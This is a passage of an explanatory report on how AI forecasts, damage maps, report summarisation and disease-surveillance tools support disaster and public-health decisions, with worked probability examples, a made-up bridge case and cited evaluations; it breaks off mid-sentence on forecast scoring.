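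Before Hurricane Isaias hit Florida in October 2026, forecasters had to weigh models that disagreed. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that traditional models first pointed towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle. On the morning of 7 October, the National Hurricane Center moved its track east but kept it west of the tracks from both DeepMind and the HCCA consensus aid. It also issued coastal watches, partly because the eastern forecasts predicted a stronger, faster storm. That night it was still giving DeepMind and HCCA more weight and had begun to issue warnings.

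Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on the evening of 9 October. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead, while the European and American physics-based ensembles predicted it at least 24 hours too late. The analysis came from HurriLab, a company founded by Hogsett, who also co-wrote DeepMind's paper. The NHC's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better than DeepMind's model did.

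The NHC deliberately changes its forecast gradually, accepting some loss of accuracy, because a county cannot start an evacuation at noon, cancel it at six and start again at midnight. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its predicted track kept shifting from run to run. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. But gradual changes can also delay a correct warning, as with Isaias, when forecasters cautiously followed a model that turned out to be right.

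In Franklin's preliminary figures for 2026, up to 6 September, DeepMind's model beat the official track forecast by as much as 30% at five days. It roughly matched the official forecast on wind strength, where HCCA did best. Franklin also worked on the *Nature* paper. The Atlantic had only one hurricane all year, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so the 2026 results will be much more informative about Pacific storms than Atlantic ones.

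### When a probability justifies acting

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast does not tell an emergency manager what to do. Suppose she has medical supplies in a warehouse beside the river. Moving them costs 50,000 and would avoid a loss of 500,000 if the warehouse flooded. If she moves them, she pays 50,000 whatever happens. If she leaves them, her expected loss is the probability of a flood multiplied by 500,000. Moving them is cheaper on average when:

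probability of a flood > cost of acting ÷ avoidable loss = 50,000 ÷ 500,000 = 10%

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule.

| Chance of a flood | Expected loss if the supplies stay | Cost of moving them | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25,000 | 50,000 | Leave them |
| 10% | 50,000 | 50,000 | No difference |
| 30% | 150,000 | 50,000 | Move them |

The loss in the formula includes only what acting would prevent. If the trucks could save just half of the supplies, the threshold would rise to 20%. The threshold also varies between decisions about the same hazard. Moving a parked ambulance costs almost nothing, so it is worth doing at a much lower probability than closing a hospital.

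Poor calibration can lead the manager to the wrong choice. If the model gives an 8% chance of flooding when floods actually follow 15% of the time, she will leave the supplies where they are, saving 50,000 but facing an expected loss of 75,000. The NHC's seven-day outlooks for the Atlantic had this kind of error in 2025, when storms formed more often than the forecasters' probabilities of 10% to 30% implied.

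The simple rule also assumes she has to decide now. Suppose today's forecast puts the chance of a flood at 12%. There is a 30% chance that tomorrow's forecast will raise this to 40%; otherwise, it will rule a flood out. Moving the supplies tomorrow would cost 80,000 because she would need to hire extra trucks. If she waits, she will pay this only if the forecast worsens, so her expected cost is 24,000. Waiting is better than paying 50,000 today, even though the probability is already above the 10% threshold. But if the road to the warehouse will be under water by tomorrow, she should move them today. A longer lead time is valuable partly because it lets people wait for a better forecast and still have time to act.

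Deaths do not fit easily into the formula. An official could assign a sum of money to each life, but people disagree about the sum, and evacuating frail patients from a nursing home can itself kill some of them. The rule is also unfair if it counts only financial losses. Suppose protecting a district costs 1 million, and would save 50 million in property in a rich district but 5 million in a poor one. Officials following the rule would protect the rich district once the risk reached 2%, but the poor one only at 20%, even if the same number of people lived in each.

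The rule also leaves out how false alarms affect people's response to later warnings. Someone who acts whenever the risk is just above 10% will act unnecessarily about nine times out of ten. That may be acceptable when protecting a warehouse, but residents who have left home nine times for nothing may stay the tenth time. An official deciding on an evacuation therefore has to consider how this warning will affect the response to the next one.

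### From images to labelled buildings

After a disaster, damage-mapping software usually starts with satellite or drone images and a map of building outlines. Many systems line up images from before and after the disaster, crop out each building and have a model compare the two views. The model labels the building, often on a four-step scale from no damage to destroyed, and the software colours it on a map. Other systems use only the later image and an older map to locate where buildings stood.

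Overhead images show mostly roofs. If the ground floor of an apartment block collapses and the upper floors drop straight down, the roof may look almost intact. Floodwater can ruin the inside of a house without marking the roof, and a blue tarpaulin or a half-finished extension can look like damage. Cloud and smoke may hide everything. In satellite images taken at an angle, tall buildings appear to lean away from their outlines, so the model may assess part of the street or the building next door instead.

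Models also make mistakes on types of buildings that were not in their training data. A model trained on American suburbs can recognize a missing shingle roof, but it may misjudge damage on a hillside of small concrete houses with metal roofs. High accuracy in one disaster is therefore weak evidence that a model will be accurate in the next.

People make some of the same mistakes. In *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (2025), Manzini and colleagues compared damage labels from satellite and drone images of 15,814 buildings after three American hurricanes. The labels disagreed for 29% of the buildings. The satellite labels understated damage by at least 20% relative to the drone labels, so a model that matched the satellite labels perfectly could still miss a lot of damage.

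### Three maps of Venezuela

Two earthquakes, of magnitudes 7.2 and 7.5, struck Venezuela 39 seconds apart on 24 June 2026, killing more than 6,500 people. The coast north of Caracas was hit hardest, with over 250 collapsed buildings, according to *When Nothing Was Clear, Venezuelans Built a Shared Map of the Damage* (Cox, 2026).

Microsoft's AI for Good Lab produced one of the maps with its HASTE system. Pulzo's *Gigante tecnológico usó inteligencia artificial para rescate de desaparecidos en Venezuela* (2026) reported that the lab had analysed more than 29,000 buildings in the coastal town of Catia La Mar by the evening of 26 June. González (2026), in *La tecnología geoespacial y la IA analizan los edificios afectados*, describes the work as a joint effort with Planetary Computer, Microsoft's platform for satellite data.

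The lab has published a method that handles unfamiliar buildings by training a new model after each disaster. A person marks some damaged and undamaged areas in the new images, and the model learns from these examples before labelling the rest. *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (Robinson et al., 2023) reports a test of the method after a tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi. The method took under two hours per satellite scene. The model found 80% of the damaged buildings, and 86% of the buildings it flagged were damaged.

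Those figures may not apply to a Venezuelan town, where most of the damage may be harder to see from above and a smaller share of buildings may be seriously damaged. Suppose that 2% of 29,000 buildings, or 580, have serious damage, and that a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. It would flag 464 of them and 853 buildings without serious damage, so about one flag in three would be correct. Checking 1,317 buildings is still far quicker than checking 29,000. But the model would miss 116 seriously damaged buildings, and people trapped in them could die if rescuers treated unflagged buildings as safe.

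NASA released a second map, covering the whole country, on 29 June. *NASA Estimates Nearly 59,000 Structures in Venezuela Devastated by Earthquakes* (Pena, 2026) reports that Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek of Oregon State University used radar from the Sentinel-1 satellite to estimate that 58,870 structures were damaged or destroyed. Radar works through cloud and at night. Analysts usually look for places where the radar echo changed more than normal between two passes. Damage can cause such changes, but so can construction or wet ground.

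The researchers' estimate was experimental, and Pandey (2026), in *Satellite Data*, called it preliminary. Pena's headline nevertheless used "devastated" in place of "damaged or destroyed". Cox reports that just over 17,000 people lost their homes. If both figures are roughly right, most of the 58,870 structures cannot have been occupied homes that the earthquakes destroyed. Many probably had lighter damage, and some may have had none. An official who read only the headline could request far too many tents.

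People built the third map and supplied its damage reports. Cloud was blocking the satellites, so a team at Esri Venezuela, the local distributor of Esri's mapping software, started with information from the ground. It had begun its first dashboard before midnight on the day of the earthquakes. Residents and organisations had set up websites for reporting collapsed buildings and missing relatives, and the best known of these fed a shared map that sorted buildings into total loss, severe damage and partial damage. According to Human Progress, volunteer developers abroad used AI to build such sites within hours, so AI helped here by speeding up the programming.

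Residents can see damage that a satellite cannot, such as a cracked column, but they can also report the same building twice or mistake harmless cracks for dangerous ones. The earthquakes had damaged phone towers and cut the power, so some of the worst-hit places may have sent the fewest reports. When the government began issuing bulletins on the fourth day, the team displayed the public's reports and the confirmed official figures separately on one dashboard. Users could then see where the two disagreed, which a merged total would have hidden.

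| Map | Source | Time after the earthquakes | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esri Venezuela and volunteers | Residents' reports, later also official figures | First dashboard under way the same night | Reported damage, missing and rescued people |
| Microsoft's HASTE analysis | Satellite images | Two days | Over 29,000 buildings in one town |
| Oregon State University, released by NASA | Satellite radar | Five days | The whole country |

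The clearest account of use is about the map that people built. Rescuers carried printed maps into the collapse zones, and engineers inspected buildings with mobile apps. By the second day, the shared site held more than 1,400 maps, images and other items, so the team had to give each one a code to keep track of it. A script also checked every ten minutes for aftershocks, which could endanger people in damaged buildings. Cox writes for Esri, which sells the software, but the uses described are specific and plausible.

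Rescuers still had to find survivors building by building, first with dogs, then with listening devices and cameras. Eight days after the earthquakes, they freed a security guard from a collapsed seven-story building in Catia La Mar. They had made contact with him four days earlier, and a faster map could not have shortened the rescue from that point, because they had to dig without bringing the rest of the building down on him.

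### CLARKE and the shortage of people to look at drone images

Drones can fly below the clouds and photograph much smaller details than satellites can, but they produce more images than people at a disaster have time to examine. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) report in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* that drone teams at recent American disasters delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes a day. Their system at Texas A&M University, CLARKE, labels the damage to each building in the images.

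The researchers trained the model on 21,716 labelled buildings from earlier disasters and taught 91 disaster workers to use it. During the responses to Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, it assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. The university has also advertised a rate of 2,000 homes in seven minutes, about 12 times as fast. The two rates may cover different parts of the work. The slower rate is the better guide for planning because it comes from real disasters.

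Before CLARKE can start, a crew has to reach the area, get permission to fly, photograph it and upload the images. HASTE can cover a whole town without sending anyone there, but only once a satellite has passed over and the view is clear. CLARKE is therefore better suited to assessing particular neighbourhoods in detail, and HASTE to deciding which neighbourhoods to look at first. Both rely on people to label examples beforehand, and an engineer still has to decide whether a family can go back into a house.

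### Whether the map gets help there sooner

Faster analysis can make little difference to when help arrives. Suppose cloud delays the first usable image by 36 hours, and software then maps the damage in ten minutes instead of the six hours analysts would need. The analysis is 36 times as fast, but the map arrives only 14% sooner. The rescue team arrives no sooner if the only road is blocked until the third day.

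An accurate map also may not change where anyone goes. Local fire crews may already know which blocks collapsed, so the map would only confirm their plan. It is more likely to help a national agency or a foreign team that has just arrived and doesn't know the area. The accuracy figures from Rolling Fork and the processing times from Debby and Helene do not measure how much the maps helped either group. The printed maps in Venezuela are evidence that rescuers used the information, but not of how their search would have gone without it.

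Emergency managers could measure how a damage map affects their response with little extra work. Before opening the map, a coordinator would record where she intended to send the next teams. Afterwards, she would record any changes, and the teams would report when they arrived and what they found. If analysts cannot map every district at once, they could also map districts that seem equally urgent in random order, then compare how soon help reached the worst-damaged buildings in each.

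## Combining reports into one picture for emergency managers

During a flood, an emergency operations centre receives forecasts and damage maps, along with radio messages from fire crews, gauge readings, road closures, hospital bed counts and many social media posts. Staff try to combine this information into a common operating picture, a single, continually updated view of the incident that every responding organisation uses. It is usually a map with a log of events, which staff condense every few hours into a written situation report.

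People still do much of the work of combining reports by hand, because the systems that hold the information often use different software and incompatible data formats. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) quotes a county official as saying, "We're still hand jamming that information and it's 2026." *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, concludes that poor data management keeps agencies from sharing information and making decisions in real time. AI tools could take over some of the copying and sorting, but their mistakes can be serious because they also influence which reports staff see and believe.

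### From incoming reports to a situation report

| Step | What the software does | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Discards messages unrelated to the incident | Discards a call for help |
| Remove duplicates | Groups messages about the same event | Merges two fires on one street |
| Locate | Turns "by the old mill" into a point on the map | Picks a mill in the next county |
| Classify | Labels a report as damage, a request for rescue and so on | Labels a rescue request as general news |
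| Check | Compares a claim with other sources | Treats a copied report as confirmation |
| Summarise | Condenses many reports into a few lines | Leaves out a disagreement |
| Draft | Writes a situation report or a public alert | States a guess as a fact |

On 30 January 2026, an app that uses AI to summarise dispatch radio told people near Frederick, Colorado, that firefighters were battling a "commercial blaze" downtown. The app had misinterpreted radio traffic from a training exercise, according to Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents* (2026). Fadurudeen's *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which test messages from the US National Weather Service entered an AI tool as real alerts. This mistake is fairly easy to prevent with written alerts, which can carry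 a field that marks them as tests, but radio conversations have no such field.

It is hard to notice when a filter discards an important post. Suppose 10,000 posts arrive in an evening and 100 of them ask for rescue. A filter with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% would pass on 90 of the requests and 495 other posts, so staff would have 585 posts to read instead of 10,000. The other ten requests would be among the 9,415 discarded posts. Someone who checked 200 of these at random would have only about a one-in-five chance of finding any of the requests, so staff would learn very little about the filter's safety from an occasional spot check.

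Removing duplicates saves reading time, but it also affects how strongly staff should believe a report. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that a bridge has flooded, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a post reporting a flooded bridge is three times as likely to appear if the bridge really has flooded. Each independent post then triples the odds:

odds after n independent posts = (1 ÷ 4) × 3ⁿ

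One post raises the probability to 43%, and three raise it to 87%. If the second and third posts only copy the first one's photograph, the probability should stay at 43%. Copies of false reports may be especially common. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (2025) cites a study in which users of Twitter, now X, retweeted false news 70% more often than accurate reports. It adds that interest in a viral post can halve in under two hours, so corrections often arrive after most people have seen the post.

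Researchers at Texas A&M University have developed CrisisSense-LLM, a language model that sorts social media posts. They fine-tuned it on human-labelled posts from several disasters. The model labels each post by the type of event, whether it is informative and the type of humanitarian information it contains. For example, it might label "Water's up to the porch, two kids here, need a boat" as a flood, informative and a request for rescue. Rescue coordinators could then call up only the posts relevant to them.

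These labels do not show whether a post is true or when its author saw the water. The researchers want to develop the tool into an assistant that emergency staff can ask questions, but nobody has yet used it during a disaster, according to Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026).

### Three reports about one bridge

A made-up case shows what can go wrong when software summarises conflicting reports. At 5 pm, a county emergency manager wants to send buses to a nursing home in a low-lying district. The shortest route crosses the Mill Road bridge, and the centre has three reports about the bridge.

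| Source | Report | Time observed | Time received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire crew, by radio | Crossed safely, water just below the deck | 4:20 pm | 4:25 pm |
| Resident's post with a photograph | Water over the road, cars turning back | Unknown | 4:50 pm |
| Road agency's database | Open | 2:30 pm | 4:55 pm |

A language model might summarise the reports like this: "The Mill Road bridge is open. Fire crews have crossed it safely, although residents report some water in the area." The summary reads well, and the manager could trace each part of it to a report. She would probably send the buses over the bridge.

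The summary presents a direct contradiction as a minor qualification. It also omits the times, which change what the reports mean. The road agency's entry arrived last but describes the bridge as it was two and a half hours ago. The river has been rising all afternoon, so the bridge could have been open at 2:30, nearly under water at 4:20 and flooded by 4:50, which would make all three reports correct. The photograph could also show another bridge, or last year's flood. Counting two reports of "open" against one of "flooded" would not help, because neither "open" report describes the bridge now.

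A summary that keeps the source, time and confidence of each report could read: "Mill Road bridge: current status uncertain. A fire crew crossed at 4:20 pm with water just below the deck. A resident's photograph, received at 4:50 pm, shows water over the road, but its time and place are unconfirmed. The road agency lists the bridge as open but last checked at 2:30 pm. Confidence that buses can cross is low." This version is longer, but the manager can use it to decide what to do next. She can ask the nearest crew to check the bridge and send the buses the long way round in the meantime.

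The confidence label should show how likely the claim about the bridge is to be true now, not how reliable its source is. The fire crew is very reliable, but its report is 40 minutes old and the river is rising.

A shared picture can also spread the mistake. If the centre's map shows the bridge as open, the ambulance service may repeat that in its own update, which then looks like independent confirmation when it reaches the centre. All the organisations may then share the same wrong understanding of the bridge. Keeping the original source attached to the claim would let staff see that the ambulance service was only repeating their own map. Barr and colleagues include such records of where data came from among the technologies they recommend for emergency management.

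### When information is missing or out of date

A summary can also mislead because the software never received the latest information. When reporters asked a chatbot run by Cal Fire, California's fire agency, whether the Ranch Fire was contained, it replied that the "latest" update, from 10 June, put the fire at 50% contained. That update was six days old (The Markup, *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot*, 2025). The chatbot gave the date, so a careful reader could have noticed that the update was old.

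Fadurudeen measured what happens when a model has no access to official warnings. He built 117 test cases from National Weather Service data and ran them through versions of a preparedness assistant based on Anthropic's Claude. An official alert was in force in 69 of the cases.

| Version of the assistant | Responses that implied calm during an alert |
|---|---|
| Saw the alerts, full instructions | 0 of 66 |
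| Saw the alerts, neutral instructions | 0 of 69 |
| Could not see alerts, neutral instructions | 26 of 69 (38%) |
| Could not see alerts, told to disclose this | 31 of 69 (45%) |

The assistant implied that there was no alert by giving advice suited to an ordinary day, though it never explicitly said so. Telling it to say that it could not see alerts did not reduce the problem, which suggests that a general disclaimer is a poor substitute for the missing data.

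Access to the alerts did not make the assistant reliable either. With neutral instructions, it raised some alarm in 28 of the 32 control cases where no alert was in force. The full instructions reduced this to zero. An agency therefore has to test a tool both when alerts are in force and when they are not. It also needs people to read the answers, because an automated search for telltale phrases missed 53 of the 57 falsely reassuring responses. Only one person labelled the responses, so the exact rates are less certain than the large differences between versions.

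Language models answer factual questions much more accurately when they can query a database. In *AI4Fire*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions about wildfire records. None answered more than 16% correctly from the question alone, but all reached at least 88% with a tool for searching the records. When forecasting how many staff a fire would need, none beat the simple rule of repeating today's number. An emergency manager could reasonably use a model with such a tool to retrieve past staffing figures, but should be wary of its forecasts.

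### The AISHA situation room

In *From Data to Decisions*, Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner (2026) of the humanitarian organisation iMMAP describe AISHA, an AI system they designed to preserve uncertainty. It searches a range of sources, organises the evidence and compares the sources. It then produces several interpretations, each with a confidence level and a list of the assumptions behind it. Human analysts review the work at critical stages.

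For the Mill Road bridge, a system like this might offer two interpretations: the river has covered the bridge since 4:20 pm, or the photograph shows somewhere else. If it listed both, staff would know to check where and when the resident took the photograph. The system's confidence levels would be useful only if they were well calibrated.

Pizzini and colleagues say they have piloted the system in disaster and crisis settings, and that it can reduce mental overload and make analysts' judgements easier to trace. They name no incident and give no figures, so these benefits are only the designers' impression. They also do not report how often the confidence levels proved right.

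### How much of the evidence comes from real disasters

Field evidence in this area is often thin. In *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, Domfeh and Dancy (2025) reviewed 51 studies of people working with AI in disasters. They intended to include only studies with empirical evidence, but several of those they describe are conceptual. One proposes a model for emergency logistics without any performance results, and another describes a vision for a digital copy of a city.

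Many of the other studies tested prototypes or simulations. In one, a drone-based command platform reduced decision-making delays by 25% and made search and rescue 40% more efficient in simulated disasters. In another, augmented-reality software that lets teams locate people and objects through walls shortened search tasks by 15%. Domfeh and Dancy do not count how many of the 51 studies took place during real disasters, but they mention very few that did.

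The clearest example is AIDR, a platform that sorted Twitter posts after an earthquake in Pakistan. Volunteers labelled a small number of posts, a model learned from those labels and sorted the rest, and the volunteers then labelled more. This let the model adapt to an event it had not seen. The model scored 0.80 on the accuracy scale used for the hospital scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method needs a steady supply of volunteers, who can tire of labelling. The score measures only how well the model sorted posts, not whether anyone received help sooner.

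Simulations are still useful for finding a tool's faults before lives depend on it, but they can make it look better than it is because their designers choose what information arrives and how clean it is. Mary Jo Flynn-Nevins of the International Association of Emergency Managers makes the same criticism of companies' product demonstrations in *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response* (Daftari, 2026). In a real flood, half the reports may lack a location, and the most important one may come from someone who gives the wrong street name.

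### Drafting public alerts

After deciding to evacuate a district, an emergency manager has to tell its residents. Many official alerts written without AI leave out information that residents need. According to *Effective Alerts and Warnings* (Sutton, 2025), a warning should contain five things: who sent it, what the hazard is, where it will strike, when it will strike, and what people should do. Only 8.5% of the wireless alerts that American authorities sent to mobile phones between 2012 and 2022 contained all five.

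Officials also use terms that the public does not understand. In one study Sutton describes, many people could not tell whether an "evacuation warning" meant that they should leave or only prepare to. US rules now allow 360 characters in these alerts instead of 90, but many authorities still send the short version. For the flood, a complete alert could fit easily within the new limit:

"Marsh County Emergency Management: The Arden River will flood homes south of Mill Road by 9 pm tonight. Leave now. Take Highway 6 north. Do not use the Mill Road bridge."

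A language model could draft a warning in seconds and produce versions in other languages. *CrisiText* (Gonella, 2025) describes training data for this task. The researchers broke descriptions of past crises into chains of events and paired each event with a warning that followed experts' written guidelines. They added three worse warnings for each event so that a model could learn from the contrast. They then compared models trained on these examples with models given only instructions or a few samples, and also tested the models on unfamiliar kinds of crisis.

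Software could achieve much of the gain in completeness without AI. Sutton, who designed such a program and trains officials through her own business, recommends that alert software prompt the writer for each of the five elements. A form with these prompts cannot translate or simplify text as a language model can, but it will not invent a road closure. Neither can correct a mistake in the common operating picture. If the map wrongly shows the bridge as open, even a clearly written alert may send residents towards it.

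AI can produce persuasive but inaccurate public information. In October 2026, during Hurricane Isaias, a county emergency manager in Alabama published a graphic, made with a chatbot, of where a "sting jet" of high winds might strike the coast. He wanted people in his county to take the risk seriously. Laura Myers of the University of Alabama told Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, that the graphic was not meteorologically accurate. A forecaster's review before publication would probably have caught the mistake.

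### Whether people trust AI-written warnings

People generally trust government warnings more than warnings from an AI system. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Trust was highest when both sources gave the same warning. When they disagreed, participants tended to follow the more severe warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. A false alarm from an AI app could therefore make people act even if they trust the app less than the government.

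These experiments treated AI as the source of the warning. If a county uses AI to draft an alert, the county is still the source and an official is still responsible for it, which probably affects trust. In a related study of corporate crises, readers found news releases more credible when the researchers attributed them to a person rather than to AI. Cameron Piercy, one of the researchers, says the public wants to hold a person responsible (Krings, 2025, *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content*).

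Agencies also have to decide whether to tell the public when they use AI. Long's *The Disclosure Dilemma* reports that readers of public health messages did not suspect AI when the text was of professional quality and nobody mentioned it, but their trust in the source fell substantially if they found out later. The Page Center's *Building trust in AI during crises* reports that clear disclosure increased trust, especially when the message emphasised that a person had overseen it. An agency might therefore do best to explain its use of AI before any emergency, since an urgent alert has little room for an explanation.

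Average results may not apply to the people who would benefit most from translated alerts. Researchers in Austin, Texas, surveyed speakers of Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese and Korean about AI-written emergency messages. According to Texas Connect, trust in AI varied between groups, and the researchers struggled to recruit from communities that are wary of institutions. Most of the evidence on AI-written warnings also comes from what people say they trust or would do, so it cannot show how many would leave home at night because of a message on their phone.

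### Demand for AI tools and the supply of them

Two reports from August 2026 describe what American emergency managers want from AI and what companies offer them. Both are part of an initiative that the Markle Foundation set up to promote useful AI in emergency management, so neither started from a neutral position.

Greenberg and Anderson held workshops and interviews for Aspen Digital with 49 people from 37 organisations. Officials from 14 states, counties, cities and towns discussed which of their tasks took the most time and money. They named situational awareness most often, regardless of the size of the place or the hazards it faced. A rural manager described "constantly having to filter through a lot of white noise" to find what mattered. Fourteen jurisdictions are too few to represent the country, but Barr and colleagues heard the same complaint in separate exercises with emergency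 managers. The officials chose public information and warning more often than situational awareness when asked which function was most critical for saving lives.

In the RAND report *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) found 1,179 AI products from 717 companies that could support emergency management. Over half were for responding to disasters, while only 12% helped agencies prepare for them. More than 40% were general-purpose products not designed for emergencies. One of the clearest gaps was in tools for coordinating several organisations, and a common operating picture depends on such coordination.

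Jensen and colleagues worked almost entirely from public information, which they collected with the help of language models and then verified. They did not observe whether agencies used the products or how well the products performed. The catalogue therefore shows that companies are selling many products, but not that any of them work in a disaster. They list whether language models can effectively support emergency management tasks as an open question.

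Most of the products stop working without an internet connection, which a flood or earthquake can cut. An agency that relies on one of them needs a way to keep its map and log up to date by radio and on paper. Jensen and colleagues also describe privacy risk as "near-universal" among the products. A combined picture may include the addresses of people who need oxygen or cannot walk, which would help rescuers but might also help burglars. Daftari describes one company's plan to let residents register such needs before a disaster.

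### Small staffs and slow purchasing

Greenberg and Anderson note that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have nobody dedicated to the work. An office like this could gain a lot from software that sorts reports, because it has nobody else to do it. But one person would have to choose the product, connect it to the county's other systems and learn to use it, then check its summaries while running the response. One in five of the products in RAND's catalogue needs another product to function, and 68% of the companies do not publicly advertise round-the-clock technical help, so a manager may have nobody to call if the software fails at night.

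Purchasing is another obstacle. Most companies do not publish their prices, and even RAND's researchers could not assemble reliable figures. A small county cannot easily tell whether it can afford a product, or whether it could keep paying once a grant runs out. Large agencies already own systems that they cannot easily replace. Daftari reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency considered rebuilding parts of its crisis management system but expected the work to take two to three years and cost $16 million to $25 million. It chose to move the system to an existing company's cloud service instead. Other agencies often prefer to connect the systems they have, so a new AI tool has to work with old software to be of much use to them.

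Some staff have started using AI without waiting for their agencies to buy it. Bittle reports that most emergency management agencies do not permit generative AI, but experts believe its use is already widespread. The officials in Greenberg and Anderson's workshops mentioned language models most often, and used them for research, notes, translation and incident plans. Some used an employer-approved version, while others used personal accounts and said they entered only public information. That precaution protects residents' privacy but also keeps the radio log and other internal reports out of the model's summary.

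## Disease surveillance and hospital-capacity forecasts for public administrators

A regional health official deciding whether hospitals should postpone planned surgery cannot check an outbreak directly, as an emergency manager can by sending a crew to a bridge, because the illness is spread over thousands of people. She relies on hospitals and laboratories for regular counts of admissions and confirmed cases, and on news reports, other governments and local rumours to alert her to unusual events.

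Surveillance counts are easy to compare from week to week but slow to arrive. *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, 2026) puts the lag in American surveillance at one to two weeks. News reports can arrive sooner, but almost all of them are irrelevant. AI tools help mainly by sorting the news and forecasting the counts.

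### From a radio report to a ministry

The World Health Organization (WHO) leads the best-known sorting system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS). More than 110 countries use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. It gathers news, official announcements and social media posts in many languages from over 13,000 sources (*The World Health Organization's public health intelligence activities*). Version 2.0, which the EIOS newsletter dates to October 2025, can also transcribe and translate radio broadcasts and automatically detect possible signals (Health Tech World's *WHO upgrades public health intelligence system*).

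Suppose a local radio station reports that eleven guests at a funeral have fallen ill with fever and bleeding. Disease-surveillance software transcribes and translates the broadcast, then uses keywords to sort it by disease, symptom and place. By evening, four newspapers have repeated the story, but these copies add no evidence. Software can group some copies, but analysts still have to remove duplicates and irrelevant articles themselves.

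*Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health agency, screens new articles. Each weekday morning, the officer on duty reads them and picks out any that meet at least one of five criteria, such as an unusual event or a risk of international spread. The officer then checks the story against official sources and judges whether it matters for Germany. The team decides at a daily meeting whether to report it. Approved signals go to the health ministry in daily and weekly reports. On Tuesdays, a small selection is discussed in a teleconference that includes the federal states' health authorities.

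Disease surveillance agencies pass on very little of the information they collect. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea*, counted 99,945 items on the Korean agency's EIOS dashboard in five months of 2023. The agency's eight trained staff identified 2,844 signals and, after verification, 425 events that might threaten the country. The agency shared 96 of these events with people outside it.

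When an agency monitors more sources, its staff have more results to read. For two weeks, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues compared the German team's usual 56 sources with a list of more than 1,000.

| | 56 sources | Over 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Articles to screen | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Reported signals found, out of 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Articles per signal | 76 | 2,222 |

At five seconds per article, the short list would take about ten minutes a day and the long one about five hours. The long list yielded one more signal and a median gain of half a day. The other four signals came only from restricted official channels. More than a third of the team's usual sources were inactive, which had gone unnoticed because nobody routinely checked them.

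The true sensitivity is probably lower than these figures, because the 20 signals were the ones the team had reported, so the table omits any threat that everyone missed. The figures also predate version 2.0, whose automated detection could make the longer list manageable if it discards the right articles.

### How early these systems detect outbreaks

Kim and colleagues found that the Korean agency spotted eight events an average of 20 days before WHO posted them, including diphtheria in Guinea (38 days) and Nipah virus in India (16 days). But the agency learned of seven other events from WHO's site, and it had not classed five more of WHO's postings as events. WHO's analysts also use EIOS, so they may have seen the same articles just as early, and the 20-day lead may mostly reflect how long WHO takes to publish.

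EIOS performs much less well when its alerts are compared with the start of each outbreak. *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* tested EIOS and a similar system, HealthMap, on influenza outbreaks in 24 countries. Only 22 of 238 outbreaks were detected within two weeks of their onset. In 15 countries, EIOS typically raised the alarm when the outbreak was more than half over. Newspapers have little reason to report the first cases of ordinary flu, so these systems may do better with an unfamiliar disease. They may also do worse where there are few local news sources or the software handles the language badly.

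Different systems miss different events. In *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems*, an older test on bird flu events from March 2010, six systems each detected between 31% and 38% of the events, but together they detected 72%.

After COVID-19 emerged, companies such as Canada's BlueDot drew attention for having flagged the pneumonia cluster in Wuhan by the end of December 2019. Software that scans the news can detect an outbreak only after somebody has noticed the patients and written about them, so doctors in Wuhan noticed this one first. WHO describes EIOS as a key component of its intelligence work during the pandemic, but WHO leads the system, so this is not an independent assessment.

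An early signal also has to lead to a decision. In Germany, the team reported signals a median of two days after they first appeared, four times the half-day gained by using the longer list of sources. Only two of the six officers agreed that signals found through EIOS lead to public health action, although the officers disagreed about whether informing a ministry counts as action.

### Combining and scoring admission forecasts

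Once a disease is spreading, officials need to know how many patients to expect. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs FluSight, a project in which outside teams forecast flu admissions every week. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* describes an entry from the 2024–25 season. For each of 53 places and each of the next three weeks, a team submitted 23 percentiles, from the 1st (the number it gave admissions a 1% chance of falling below) to the 99th. These form a median and 11 intervals around it.

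The CDC combines the teams' forecasts by taking the median of their values at each percentile. For 2 December, the CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) reports 53 forecasts from 43 groups and a likely range of 14,200 to 53,300 admissions in the week ending 19 December. The top of the range is almost four times the bottom, so a hospital would still find it hard to plan its winter staffing.

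A good forecast has to be narrow enough to be useful and wide enough to be honest. The interval score measures both:

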